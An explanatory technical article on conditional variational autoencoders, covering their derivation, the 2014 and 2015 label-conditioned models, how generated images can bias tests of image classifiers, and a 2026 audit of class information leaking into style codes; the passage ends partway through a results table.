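# Conditional variational autoencoders: generating images of a chosen class and using them to test what a classifier has learned

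## What a variational autoencoder is, and what a generated image can show about a classifier

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a machine-learning model that produces new examples of a chosen class. Given a label, such as "3", and a vector of random numbers, it returns an image of a handwritten 3. A different random vector gives another 3, perhaps thinner or more slanted. Because each image comes with a label, researchers have used such models to test other programs, mostly image classifiers. They feed in the images and look for errors, reliance on a particular feature, or the point at which the answer changes. How much such a test reveals about the classifier depends on how the images were generated and how often they show what the tester asked for.

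### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable parameters. The network outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities sum to 1. A training algorithm compares the outputs with labels that people have given to a set of images, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch. The network thus computes p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (Yang, 2022) treats a classifier as simply this conditional probability distribution.

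A generative model describes how data arise. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, present generating images from a class label as the reverse of image classification. Generation is also harder. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 pixels on a side, so a digit classifier has to get ten numbers right, while a generator has to get 784 right and make them fit together. Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, points out that if the left half of an image contains the left half of a 5, the right half cannot belong to a 0. It helps if the model selects a digit before it assigns a value to any pixel. This kind of choice is called a latent variable because it shapes the image but does not appear in the data.

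### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates each image from a single vector of numbers, the latent code z. A network called the decoder maps the code to a probability distribution over images. The code for a new image is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior. This is normally a standard Gaussian, which means that each number in the code is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

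Nobody decides by hand which number controls slant and which controls stroke width. A flexible enough function can turn plain Gaussian noise into any distribution, however structured. In Doersch's example, the function z/10 + z/‖z‖ maps a round cloud of points in the plane onto a ring. A decoder can learn a far more complicated function of this kind. Its early layers can convert the noise into something like digit identity and slant, and its later layers can render the strokes.

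Training should make the real images probable under the model. The probability of an image x is an average over all codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural decoder, and estimating it from random codes works badly because almost every code decodes to something unlike x. In Doersch's example, shifting an image of a 2 by half a pixel puts it at a squared distance of 0.2693 from the original, while a malformed digit that barely resembles a 2 is only 0.0387 away. A similarity threshold strict enough to reject the malformed digit also rejects the shifted one, so one might have to sample many thousands of digits to find an acceptable match.

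The second network, the encoder, narrows the search to codes that could plausibly have produced a given image x. For each number in the code z, it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over those codes.

The training objective follows in a few lines. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over codes drawn from q changes nothing. Bayes' rule allows one to write p(x) as p(x,z)/p(z|x). Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm then splits it in two:

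log p(x) = E[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here E is the average over codes from q, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log q minus log p, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Dropping the last term therefore leaves something that can never exceed log p(x), and writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) gives the usual form of the bound:

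log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder assigns high probability to x given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for x. The second term penalizes codes that stray from the prior. The gap between the two sides is exactly the term that the derivation dropped, which is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. Raising the bound therefore tends to improve both the generator and the encoder.

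For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior the charge has a simple formula, which Kingma and Welling derive in an appendix to the 2013 paper:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the code is a single number and the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for some image, then μ² is 1, σ² is 0.25 and ln σ² is −1.386. The penalty is therefore ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818, or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Moving the mean away from 0 accounts for 0.5 of this, and narrowing the spread accounts for the remaining 0.32. An encoder that returned μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image would have no penalty, but its codes would carry no information about the image. A penalty of 0.82 nats is justified only if reconstruction improves by more than that.

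Training requires calculating how a small change in μ or σ would affect the bound, but the decoder's input z is drawn at random, and a random draw has no derivative. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and computing z = μ + σε, rather than drawing z directly. With the values above and a draw of ε = 0.6, z is 1.3. Raising μ by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and raising σ raises z by 0.6 times as much. Ordinary calculus then gives the effect of z on the bound through the decoder. A more general estimator of the gradient already existed, but its variance was too high to be practical here. With the trick, Kingma and Welling found that one draw of ε per image was enough, provided that they processed images in batches of about 100.

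To make new images, we discard the encoder, draw a code from the prior and decode it. The KL penalty kept the training codes near the prior, so a random code probably falls in a region where the decoder has had some training. A CVAE works the same way, but its decoder also receives a label.

VAEs have a reputation for producing blurry images, which "An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders" (Kingma and Welling, 2019) attributes to the training objective. The objective heavily penalizes a model for giving real images almost no probability, but only slightly for giving probability to images unlike any in the data. A model that cannot fit the data perfectly therefore spreads its probability too widely. Some of its outputs may not be digits at all, which matters more than blur when they are used to test a classifier.

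The customary measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, which passes real and generated images through the Inception image-recognition network, summarises each set of internal activations by its mean and covariance, and reports the distance between the two summaries, so that lower means more alike. With means m and m′ and covariance matrices C and C′ it equals

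‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

which for a single feature is just the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes it as a standard tool, while noting that conclusions drawn from it depend on the number of images (Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000). There are deeper troubles. A standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 have the same mean and variance, so, as *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out, the distance between them comes out as zero although their shapes differ. And since Inception learned from colour photographs, *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) cautions that FID may suit MNIST less well.

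A simpler objection to using FID when testing classifiers is that it is computed without labels. Suppose a generator drew perfect 8s when asked for 3s and perfect 3s when asked for 8s. If it received equal numbers of both requests, its FID would be as good as that of a generator that drew the correct digit every time.

### Three labels for one image

Any test with generated images involves three labels. The requested label is the one the tester gave the generator, the depicted class is the one competent people see in the image, and the predicted label is the tested classifier's output. A program can easily compare the requested and predicted labels for a million images, but the tester wants to know how often the predicted label differs from the depicted class, and that requires a person to look at the images.

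Five patterns are possible, shown here for a request for a 3.

| Requested | Depicted | Predicted | What happened | What the automatic comparison records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Generator and classifier both right | Agreement, correctly |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Classifier wrong | Error, correctly |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Generator wrong, classifier right | False alarm |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Both wrong, in the same way | Missed error |
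| 3 | 8 | 5 | Both wrong, in different ways | Error, correctly, on a mislabelled image |

Generators do make this mistake. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) shows images made from a class label alone that depict a totally different object. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, on generated paintings. When CLIP assigned a painting to the wrong style, either the generator had not followed the prompt or CLIP had not recognised the style, and the labels alone were not enough to tell which. To address this, the study also used human judgments of the same images.

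People cannot always tell which class an image depicts, as with a smudge between a 3 and an 8. For such cases, the labelling task in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from generated images, offers a middle option for images that show some characteristics of the class but lack important ones. The cleanest approach is to keep only valid images, meaning those that belong to the task's domain and depict the requested class. If the tester keeps an image that shows no digit, a digit classifier has no correct answer to give, and any answer counts against it.

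### How far disagreement can lie from error

Checking every image by eye would undo the savings in labor from generating them, but a rough estimate of how often the generator fails is enough to put limits on the classifier's error rate. For a given set of generated images, let D be the fraction whose predicted class differs from the requested class, M the fraction whose requested class differs from the class depicted, and E the classifier's true error rate, which is the fraction whose predicted class differs from the class depicted.

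If the prediction matches the depicted class and the depicted class matches the request, then the prediction matches the request. So whenever prediction and request differ, at least one of the other two pairs must differ as well, which means D ≤ E + M. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives E ≤ D + M. Together:

D − M ≤ E ≤ D + M

The disagreement rate can be wrong about the true error rate by at most the share of mislabelled images.

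Suppose, for example, that the classifier disagrees with the requested label on 80 of 1,000 generated digits, and that 50 of the 1,000 images do not show the requested digit. If all 50 mislabelled images are among the 80 disagreements, and the classifier correctly named the digit shown in each, it made 30 errors. If it instead gave the requested label to all 50, it was wrong on those as well as on the 80, for a total of 130 errors. The true error rate is therefore between 3% and 13%.

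Which end is more plausible depends on the classifier. E − D equals the rate of missed errors minus the rate of false alarms. A competent classifier will usually identify what an image shows, so most mislabelled images will produce false alarms and D will overstate the error. But if the generator and classifier learned from the same badly labelled data, they may share its mistakes, and then D will understate the error. Very close agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If disagreement is 2% and 5% of images are mislabelled (again invented figures), the classifier must have repeated the wrong label on at least 3% of all images, so its true error rate is at least 3%.

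Comparisons between classifiers are less reliable. Suppose two classifiers assign a class other than the requested one to 8% and 12% of the same images, and 5% of those images are mislabelled. The first classifier could have a true error rate of 13% and the second 7%, which would reverse their ranking.

In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a text-to-image model to place familiar objects in unusual scenes, and reported that classification accuracy fell by about 45%. They used an automatic object detector to discard images in which it could not find the requested object. To check the detector, they had seven people look at 699 images generated without that filter and say whether each showed the requested object, the classifier's prediction, both or neither. The detector agreed with the people on 521 images, rejected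 99 that did contain the requested object, and passed 79 that did not. It therefore passed at most 600 images (the 79 plus at most all 521 on which it agreed with the people), so at least 13% of the images it passed did not show the requested object.

A share of 13% could not by itself explain such a large fall. Nor could the use of synthetic images, since accuracy dropped by no more than 1% with plain captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. The selection step is a bigger concern. From each batch that passes the detector, the method keeps the image on which a stand-in classifier does worst, judged by the requested label. A good classifier will do badly on an image that lacks the requested object, so selection can raise the mislabelled share above what an audit of unselected images would find. The same applies whenever a tester picks images by a classifier's response, so M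 has to be measured on the images that the test actually uses.

The option "both" raises a separate problem. One caption in the study describes a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. If a classifier answers "cup", it is wrong according to the label, though a person looking at the image could reasonably give the same answer. We need a rule for scoring such images before doing the calculation above.

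Some researchers instead use a classifier to test the generator. *Enriching Earth Observation labeled data with Quantum Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with a classifier trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. It scores the generator by the share of images on which the predicted and requested labels match, assuming that the classifier errs only about 1% of the time. The same inequality applies here. If E is 1%, the mislabelled share lies within one percentage point of the disagreement rate. But E has to be 1% on the generated images, and a low error rate on real photographs does not guarantee that. The agreement rate depends on both networks, so using it to assess one requires separate information about the other.

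### What the image alone is evidence of

Suppose a CVAE trained on human-labelled digits produces a 3 with an unusually flat top. The image depends on the label, the random code and the decoder's parameters, which came from the training data. It doesn't depend on a digit classifier, so the generator would produce the same 3 if we replaced the classifier with a better one, or with one whose parameters are random. Because the image is equally likely whatever the classifier has learned, it is not evidence of what the classifier has learned about 3s.

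The image is indirect evidence about the data, since it suggests that flat-topped 3s may have been common in the training set. If the classifier learned from the same set, perhaps it relies on the flat top. To test this hypothesis, one can give the classifier 3s with and without flat tops and record its answers. Those answers can differ from one classifier to another, so they can be evidence about the one under test. The images themselves carry information about the classifier when it helps to produce them, either because its outputs serve as the generator's labels or because someone searches the codes for images that it classifies with a chosen confidence. Even then, that information is mixed with the effects of what the generator can and cannot draw.

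One valid generated image that the classifier gets wrong shows only that the classifier makes that error. The error rate over many valid images describes the classifier's performance on the generator's distribution, which differs from that of handwritten digits.

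## The first label-controlled VAEs: Kingma and colleagues in 2014, Sohn and colleagues in 2015

The first VAE with a label input came out of work on training classifiers. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) wanted to train a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which is called semi-supervised learning. One of their models could also generate images of a chosen digit, an ability later needed for testing classifiers.

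### Three models from 2014

The simplest of their models, M1, is an ordinary VAE trained on every image, labelled or not. Its encoder then turns the labelled images into codes, and a separate classifier learns from the codes. For MNIST, the encoder reduces each image from 784 numbers to 50, which makes it easier to train the classifier on a few labelled examples. But M1 has no label input, so users can't choose which digit it generates.

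M2 adds the label. To generate an image, it draws a class y from the class probabilities p(y), independently draws a code z from a standard Gaussian, and passes both to a decoder p(x|y,z). Any code can therefore be paired with any label. Ideally, the code describes features that can vary in every digit, such as slant and stroke width, and the label alone determines which digit appears. Training does not guarantee this, and *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes a generator that produced legible digits but often the wrong ones.

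For a labelled image, the encoder receives both the image and the label and returns a distribution q(z|x,y). The bound follows as it did for the plain VAE:

log p(x,y) ≥ E[log p(x|y,z) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z|x,y)]

The last two terms average to minus a KL divergence. The term log p(y) does not depend on the code, and log p(x,y) is log p(x|y) + log p(y), so we can subtract log p(y) from both sides:

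log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|y,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z))

This is the usual CVAE objective. It is the VAE bound with y supplied to both networks. The prior is still a standard Gaussian, so the penalty formula does not change.

The objective discourages the encoder from repeating the class in the code z, because information in z adds to the KL penalty and the decoder already receives the class through y. For ten equally common digits, the identity of the digit amounts to ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A code that repeated it would add 2.30 nats to the average penalty without giving the decoder any new information. The incentive is weaker if the developer gives the KL term a small weight, as many now do.

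For an unlabelled image, M2 needs a guess at the label, which comes from a third network, a classifier q(y|x). Write B(x,y) for the right-hand side of the first bound above, which scores how well the model accounts for the image under label y. Then

log p(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) B(x,y) + H(q(y|x))

where the sum runs over all classes and H is the entropy of the classifier's guess, which is larger the more evenly it spreads its probability. Suppose B is −100 for the label 3, −102 for the label 8, and far lower for everything else. An even split between 3 and 8 gives −101 + 0.69 = −100.31. Certainty that the digit is a 3 gives −100. The best choice is a probability of 88% for 3 and 12% for 8, which gives −99.87. Raising the bound therefore trains the classifier to favour the label under which the decoder best explains the image, although nobody has labelled it.

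The classifier appears only in the bound for unlabelled images, so it would learn nothing directly from the labelled ones. Kingma and colleagues therefore added an ordinary classification loss on the labelled images.

This arrangement has a drawback for anyone using M2 to generate test images. During training, most of the labels the decoder receives are predictions from M2's own classifier. If the classifier mislabels certain 4s as 9s, the decoder learns to draw those 4s when asked for a 9. Training only on labelled images avoids this problem, but human labelling errors can still affect the decoder.

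The third model, M1+M2, stacks the other two. M1 first learns to compress images into codes, and M2 then learns to generate M1's codes, rather than pixels, from a label and a second code.

With 100 labelled MNIST digits, ten of each class, and the rest of the 50,000 training images unlabelled, M2 misclassified 11.97% of test images. M1 did about as well (11.82%) with a transductive support vector machine, a classifier trained to place its boundaries where there are few unlabelled examples. The same kind of classifier working directly on pixels had an error of 16.81%, and the best earlier method in the comparison had an error of 8.10%. M1+M2 had an error of only 3.33%. Its lead over M2 was smaller with 3,000 labels, when M2 had an error of 3.92% and M1+M2 had 2.18%.

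The computation needed to train M2 grows in proportion to the number of classes, because the bound for an unlabelled image requires B(x,y) for every possible label. A training step takes about ten times as much computation as for M1 when there are ten digits, and would take about 1,000 times as much with 1,000 classes. Kingma and colleagues suggested skipping labels to which the classifier gives almost no probability. The stack also reduces computation by running the loop over classes on short codes. A CVAE trained only on labelled images needs no loop, because each image has one known label.

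### How a CVAE draws a requested digit

The decoder cannot use the symbol "3" directly, so we write the label as a one-hot vector, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position for the requested class and 0 elsewhere. For a 3 this is 0001000000, counting from zero. One training step on a labelled image then goes as follows:

1. Give the image and its one-hot label to the encoder, which returns μ and σ for each number in the code.
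2. Draw a code z from that distribution with the reparameterization trick.
3. Join z to the one-hot label and give the result to the decoder, which returns a probability or brightness for each pixel.
4. Compute the reconstruction term and the KL penalty, and adjust both networks to raise the bound.

To generate a 3 after training, we no longer need the encoder:

1. Write the label 3 as a one-hot vector.
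2. Draw z from a standard Gaussian.
3. Join the two and decode.

The decoder's first layer multiplies the joined code and one-hot label by a matrix of weights, and the label's single 1 selects one column of that matrix. The label therefore adds one of ten learned vectors to the code's contribution, and the later layers have to turn that shift into a different digit. A code that pushes the first layer strongly enough in another direction could override the label, and the procedure does not check which class the image depicts.

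### Fixed label, then fixed style

Kingma and colleagues gave two demonstrations of what the label and the code control. In the first, they trained a model whose code had only two numbers, fixed the label, and varied both numbers from −5 to 5. They presented the images as grids for three MNIST classes. Neighbouring codes gave similar handwriting, and the same region of the grid gave a similar style whatever the class, with upright digits on the left and slanted ones on the right.

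The range is much wider than random sampling would cover. A number from a standard Gaussian falls outside −3 to 3 only 0.27% of the time, so about 0.5% of random two-number codes have at least one number outside those limits. If the grid was evenly spaced, such codes covered about 64% of its area. The sweep is a good way to see what the code does, but a test set made from the whole grid would consist mostly of images from codes that random sampling almost never produces and on which the decoder has had little training.

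For the second demonstration they used longer codes. They encoded a test image, then decoded the same code with each of the ten labels. Each row of the figure shows a real digit followed by generated digits from 0 to 9 in the same style. They did this for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, the model also kept the look of the original sign while the digit changed.

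A row like this helps a tester because its ten images share a style and differ in class. If a classifier misreads only the 7, the style alone cannot be the cause. But the evidence that M2 can do this reliably consists of example images, and Kingma and colleagues did not count how often the depicted digit matched the requested one. Their classification results on SVHN are another reason for some caution, since the stacked model still misclassified 36.02% of the test images when trained with 1,000 labels.

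### Sohn and colleagues: an image as the condition

The name "conditional variational autoencoder" comes from *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015). Their model takes an image as the condition and outputs a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "bird" or "background", whereas a digit generator takes a label and outputs an image. In another experiment, the condition was part of a digit and the output was the rest of it.

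Sohn and colleagues wanted to handle cases in which one input has several correct outputs. For example, the upper left quarter of a digit may fit both a 4 and a 9. A network that gives a single answer minimizes its average error by blending the two, which produces a grey smear. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that a similar averaging blurs the output of a VAE trained with squared error. A random code lets the model produce a 4 on one draw and a 9 on another.

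In their paper x stands for the condition and y for the output. To avoid a clash with the notation for labels, let c be the condition and s the output. The objective is then

log p(s|c) ≥ E[log p(s|c,z)] − KL(q(z|c,s) ‖ p(z|c))

The derivation is the same as before, with c added to every term, but the prior now depends on c. M2 draws its codes from the same Gaussian for every label, whereas here another network takes c as input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian to draw from. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published review that "conditional prior" stretches the usual meaning of "prior". Sohn and colleagues note that one can instead use a fixed p(z), which gives the same form as M2's objective for labelled images.

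A learned prior makes the code cheaper when the condition already reveals something about it. For a one-number code, the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior's Gaussian is

KL = ln(σₚ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₚ)²)/(2σₚ²) − ½

where μₚ and σₚ belong to the prior. The earlier example, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, had a penalty of 0.82 nats against a standard Gaussian. If the prior network predicts μₚ = 0.8 and σₚ = 0.6 from the condition, the penalty falls to 0.18 + 0.40 − 0.50, or about 0.09 nats.

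For the digit experiment, Sohn and colleagues cut each MNIST image into quadrants, gave the model one, two or three of them, and asked for the others. They compared the CVAE with a deterministic network by the negative log-likelihood of the true remainder, for which lower is better. On the test set the results, in nats, were:

| Quadrants given | Deterministic network | CVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75 | 63.91 |
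| 2 | 62.18 | 44.73 |
| 3 | 25.99 | 20.95 |

A gap of 36 nats means that the CVAE gave the true remainder, on geometric average, more than 10¹⁵ times as much probability. The gap narrows as more quadrants are given, partly because fewer pixels are left to predict, but the advantage per pixel also falls, from about 0.06 nats to less than 0.03. With three quadrants visible, there is usually little doubt about the fourth.

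A reviewer asked whether the CVAE did better only because it had more parameters. Size does not seem to be the explanation, because Sohn and colleagues report in their published reply that a smaller CVAE, with 323,000 parameters, scored 46.83 on the two-quadrant task (lower is better), against 62.14 for a deterministic network with 638,000.

The completed digits sometimes changed identity, for instance from 3 to 5 or from 4 to 9. This is often correct in this task, since the visible quadrant may fit both digits. A CVAE's outputs can all match the condition and still belong to different classes if the condition does not determine the class. In a generator conditioned on the label 3, a change from 3 to 5 would be a fault.

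The benefit was smaller on real photographs. Sohn and colleagues segmented birds in a set of 6,033 pictures and labelled hair, skin, clothes and background in 1,046 face images. On the bird test set, a plain convolutional network labelled 92.30% of pixels correctly and the best CVAE 93.48%. But a deterministic network with a similar architecture and the same training methods, which included blanking out random blocks of the input, reached 93.78%. Most of the CVAE's gain over the plain network evidently did not come from its random code.

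The log-likelihoods on the bird test set were quite different, with the CVAE scoring 801 and the deterministic network 3,450. Pixel accuracy measures the quality of a single guess, and Sohn and colleagues fed the decoder the average code for that test. Log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gives to the particular outline that a person drew. It matters more for generating varied test images, because a model that always produced the most typical 3 would make a poor test set.

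### Different codes in training and in use

Sohn and colleagues also identified a weakness that label-controlled CVAEs share. During training, the decoder uses codes from the encoder, which receives the correct output, but after training it uses codes from the prior, which receives only the condition. Reconstructing an output from a code that describes it is easier than predicting the output, so the model may perform worse in use than a low training loss suggests.

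Their estimates of the negative log-likelihood show the size of this gap. With one quadrant given, 10,000 codes from the prior gave an estimate of 68.39, while 100 codes from the encoder, reweighted to correct for not being drawn from the prior, gave 63.91. Averaging over a finite number of codes tends to overestimate this quantity, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Even 10,000 draws from the prior had missed many of the codes that best explained the other three quadrants of the real image.

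One obvious remedy, increasing the weight on the KL penalty, is ineffective according to the paper. In their reply to the reviewers, Sohn and colleagues had said that it gave slightly better predictions in preliminary tests, so the effect was presumably small.

Sohn and colleagues proposed instead to train the decoder on codes from the prior, with no encoder and no KL term, and called this a Gaussian stochastic neural network. It removes the mismatch between training and testing, but in the quadrant task it scored 99.82, 62.41 and 26.29, no better than the deterministic network. Because the code is drawn without any knowledge of the true output, the two are unrelated for a given condition, and the decoder gets its best average log-probability by ignoring the code. For segmentation accuracy, where one good guess is enough, this model did slightly better than the CVAE (93.91% against 93.48%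 on the birds). Training on a weighted sum of the two objectives gave log-likelihoods between those of the two models.

When the condition is a label, the encoder's codes for 3s, taken together, should fill the same region as the prior. If they fill only part of it, a random code may land where the decoder was not trained to draw a 3. De (2025), in *Improving Conditional VAE with Non-Volume Preserving transformations*, criticises earlier CVAEs for assuming, wrongly in De's view, that the codes have the same distribution for every label. That seems too strong as an objection to the model itself. A flexible decoder can undo any shift that depends on the label, so the assumption need not prevent the model from fitting the data. Problems arise when the trained encoder's codes do not match the assumed distribution.

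De replaced the fixed prior with one that depends on the label and tested it on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "blonde hair". The FID of images from random codes fell from 166 to 159, which is still a poor score for faces. Changing how the decoder's error is scored improved FID much more, from 389 to 166. The baseline fixed the variance of each pixel at 1, whereas the improved model set it equal to the average squared error. If that error is 0.01, the change multiplies the weight of each pixel's error by 100. With a variance of 1, reconstruction had too little weight relative to the KL penalty, a common cause of dull, uniform samples.

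### CVAEs in 2026

Researchers still use CVAEs where the images are small or the output is not an image. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GlazyBench*, use one as a baseline for generating pictures of ceramic glazes from their colour, surface and transparency. In robotics, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) trains a CVAE on human demonstrations to produce short sequences of movements from what the robot observes. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) lists ACT among the widely used methods for learning by imitation. When controlling the robot, ACT sets the code to zero, which *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes as using the mean of the prior. This suits a robot that needs one reliable movement, but a digit generator run this way would produce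 the same image every time it was given the label 3.

A recent image CVAE shows how the design has changed. In *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) use light and a camera to compress an MNIST digit into 16 bits, and a CVAE to generate digits that fit those bits. Like Sohn and colleagues, they learn a prior that depends on the condition. The condition also rescales and shifts the decoder's internal features at every resolution, so its influence does not have to carry through from the first layer to the last. They apply no KL penalty below 0.25 nats per number in the code, which removes the incentive to remove all information from the code, and they gradually raise the penalty's weight to 0.001. At that weight, a code that repeated the digit's identity would add only about 0.002 to the loss.

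Because the penalty is so weak, the encoder's codes could drift away from the prior. Shao and colleagues therefore also decode codes sampled from the prior during training and compare the results with real images at half resolution. This is close to the combined objective of 2015. They keep the comparison coarse because an image from a random code should match the target's general shape, not its exact strokes.

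They also trained a version conditioned only on a one-hot label. Its FID was 25.18, against 20.07 for the main model, and an optical recogniser identified the right digit in 73.94% of its images. The remaining 26% includes errors in the labels and errors by the recogniser, as well as badly generated images. The recogniser gets only 81.9% of real test digits right, and the labels given to the CVAE were the recogniser's own predictions, so many of them were wrong. The main model's 81.64% is hard to interpret for a different reason, since its training included a loss computed with the same optical encoder that the test uses.

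According to De, diffusion models overtook both VAEs and generative adversarial networks for natural images in 2022. Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *DiffusionBench* that the dominant method of image generation is the diffusion transformer, a diffusion model that uses the architecture of large language models. These models can also take a class label, which Leng and colleagues' version turns into eight extra items at the start of the sequence that the network processes.

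Many of these systems still use a VAE as a compressor. It reduces the image to a smaller grid of numbers, called a code, a second model learns to generate such codes, and the VAE's decoder turns them into pixels. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenFirst*, note that the KL penalty in these VAEs usually has a weight of about one millionth. Reconstruction is then excellent, but there are gaps between the codes, and a draw from a standard Gaussian may not decode to a recognisable image. The second model therefore has to learn where the usable codes are. Normally only the second model receives the label, but *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (2026) uses a CVAE as the compressor, so that the label also guides encoding and decoding. M1+M2 divided the work in a similar way, with one model handling the pixels and another generating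 its codes from a label, as does a two-stage CVAE for testing classifiers.

*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) lists FID scores, where lower is better, for label-controlled generators on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The scores go from 2.27 for an early diffusion transformer to 0.97 for GenFirst. Xu and Wang's own generator reaches 1.11 in only three steps. Some one-step generators score 0.72, but their training minimises a Fréchet distance directly, so FID is a less independent measure of their quality.

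Even when these generators produce more realistic images, they can still bias a test of a classifier. Xu and Wang reduced their FID from 1.22 to 1.11 by also training the generator to make an auxiliary classifier recognise the requested class. They suggest that this may strengthen the features that distinguish one class from another. If so, the images could be easier to classify than real photographs, and a classifier tested on them would seem more accurate than it is.

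## When the label does not fully control the class: a 2026 audit of leakage

A CVAE is useful for testing because the requested label can serve as the correct answer. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) uses one to avoid labelling generated images by hand, which takes a lot of time. But the decoder also receives a code, and if that code carries class information (leakage), the decoder may take the class from the code instead of the label. A request for a 3 can then produce a legible 8.

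### Codes that fit the prior overall but differ by class

Suppose a CVAE has a one-number code and is trained only on 3s and 8s, in equal numbers. Its encoder gives every 3 a positive code and every 8 a negative one, and the codes of the two classes together exactly match the prior, a standard Gaussian. Comparing all the codes with the prior therefore reveals no problem. Yet the sign of the code reveals the class, so the decoder can reconstruct the right digit using the label, the sign or both.

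The difference appears only when we generate new images. When we request a 3 and draw a code from the Gaussian, the code is negative half the time, and the decoder has never received the label 3 with a negative code. It will produce a 3 if it uses the label to determine the digit, but an 8 if it uses the code. In the second case, half of all the images it generates will have the wrong label.

*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, an August 2026 paper by Duong Bach and colleagues, proves the general version. A Gaussian can be divided into equally probable regions, one for each class, so codes that reveal the class completely can still match the prior when pooled. No comparison of the pooled codes with the prior can therefore rule out such a code. This is a worst case, and the paper does not suggest that trained models look like it. Milder cases are easy to construct. If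 the codes of 3s have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and those of 8s have mean −0.8 and the same standard deviation, the pooled codes have mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior, but the sign still identifies the class 91% of the time.

For a CVAE, the mismatch between the codes used in training and those used in generation splits into two parts. Write q(z|y) for the encoder's codes for all images of class y, and q(z) for its codes for all classes together. Then

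average over y of KL(q(z|y) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; y) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where I(z; y) is the mutual information, the number of nats that the code reveals about the label on average. The last term is what a comparison of pooled codes measures. In the example with positive and negative codes it is zero, while I(z; y) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is everything there is to know about a choice between two equally common classes.

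The usual KL penalty also allows class information in the code. Averaged over the training images, the penalty equals the information the code carries about all the encoder's inputs, plus the same last term. It therefore limits the total information, any part of which may be about the class. As with M2, there is little pressure on the encoder to leave the class out if the penalty has a small weight.

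### The audit

The model that Bach and colleagues study most closely, F-CS-WAE, is a relative of the CVAE. Its decoder receives a 64-number class code in place of a one-hot label, along with a 128-number style code. To generate a 3, one draws the class code from a distribution reserved for 3s and the style code from a standard Gaussian. F-CS-WAE is also a Wasserstein autoencoder, so training compares the pooled style codes with the Gaussian and imposes no KL penalty on individual images. The encoder therefore incurs no penalty for repeating the class in the style code, which probably makes this model more prone to leakage than a CVAE with a full KL penalty.

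The audit used three measurements. The first was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the pooled style codes and the prior, which is zero when two distributions match. For the second, Bach and colleagues encoded 2,048 test images, trained a linear classifier (a "probe") to predict the class from 80% of the style codes, and scored it on the rest. With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The third was the share of generated images that a separate classifier, trained only on real images, assigned to the requested class. The results on MNIST were:

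| Model | MMD from prior | Probe accuracy | Images assigned to requested digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0002 | 87.4% | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0002 | 73.9% | – |
| FactorVAE | 0.0009 | 75.9% | – |
| WAE-MMD | 0.0576 | 93.0% | – |
| F-CS-WAE | 0.0013 | 100.0% | 16% |
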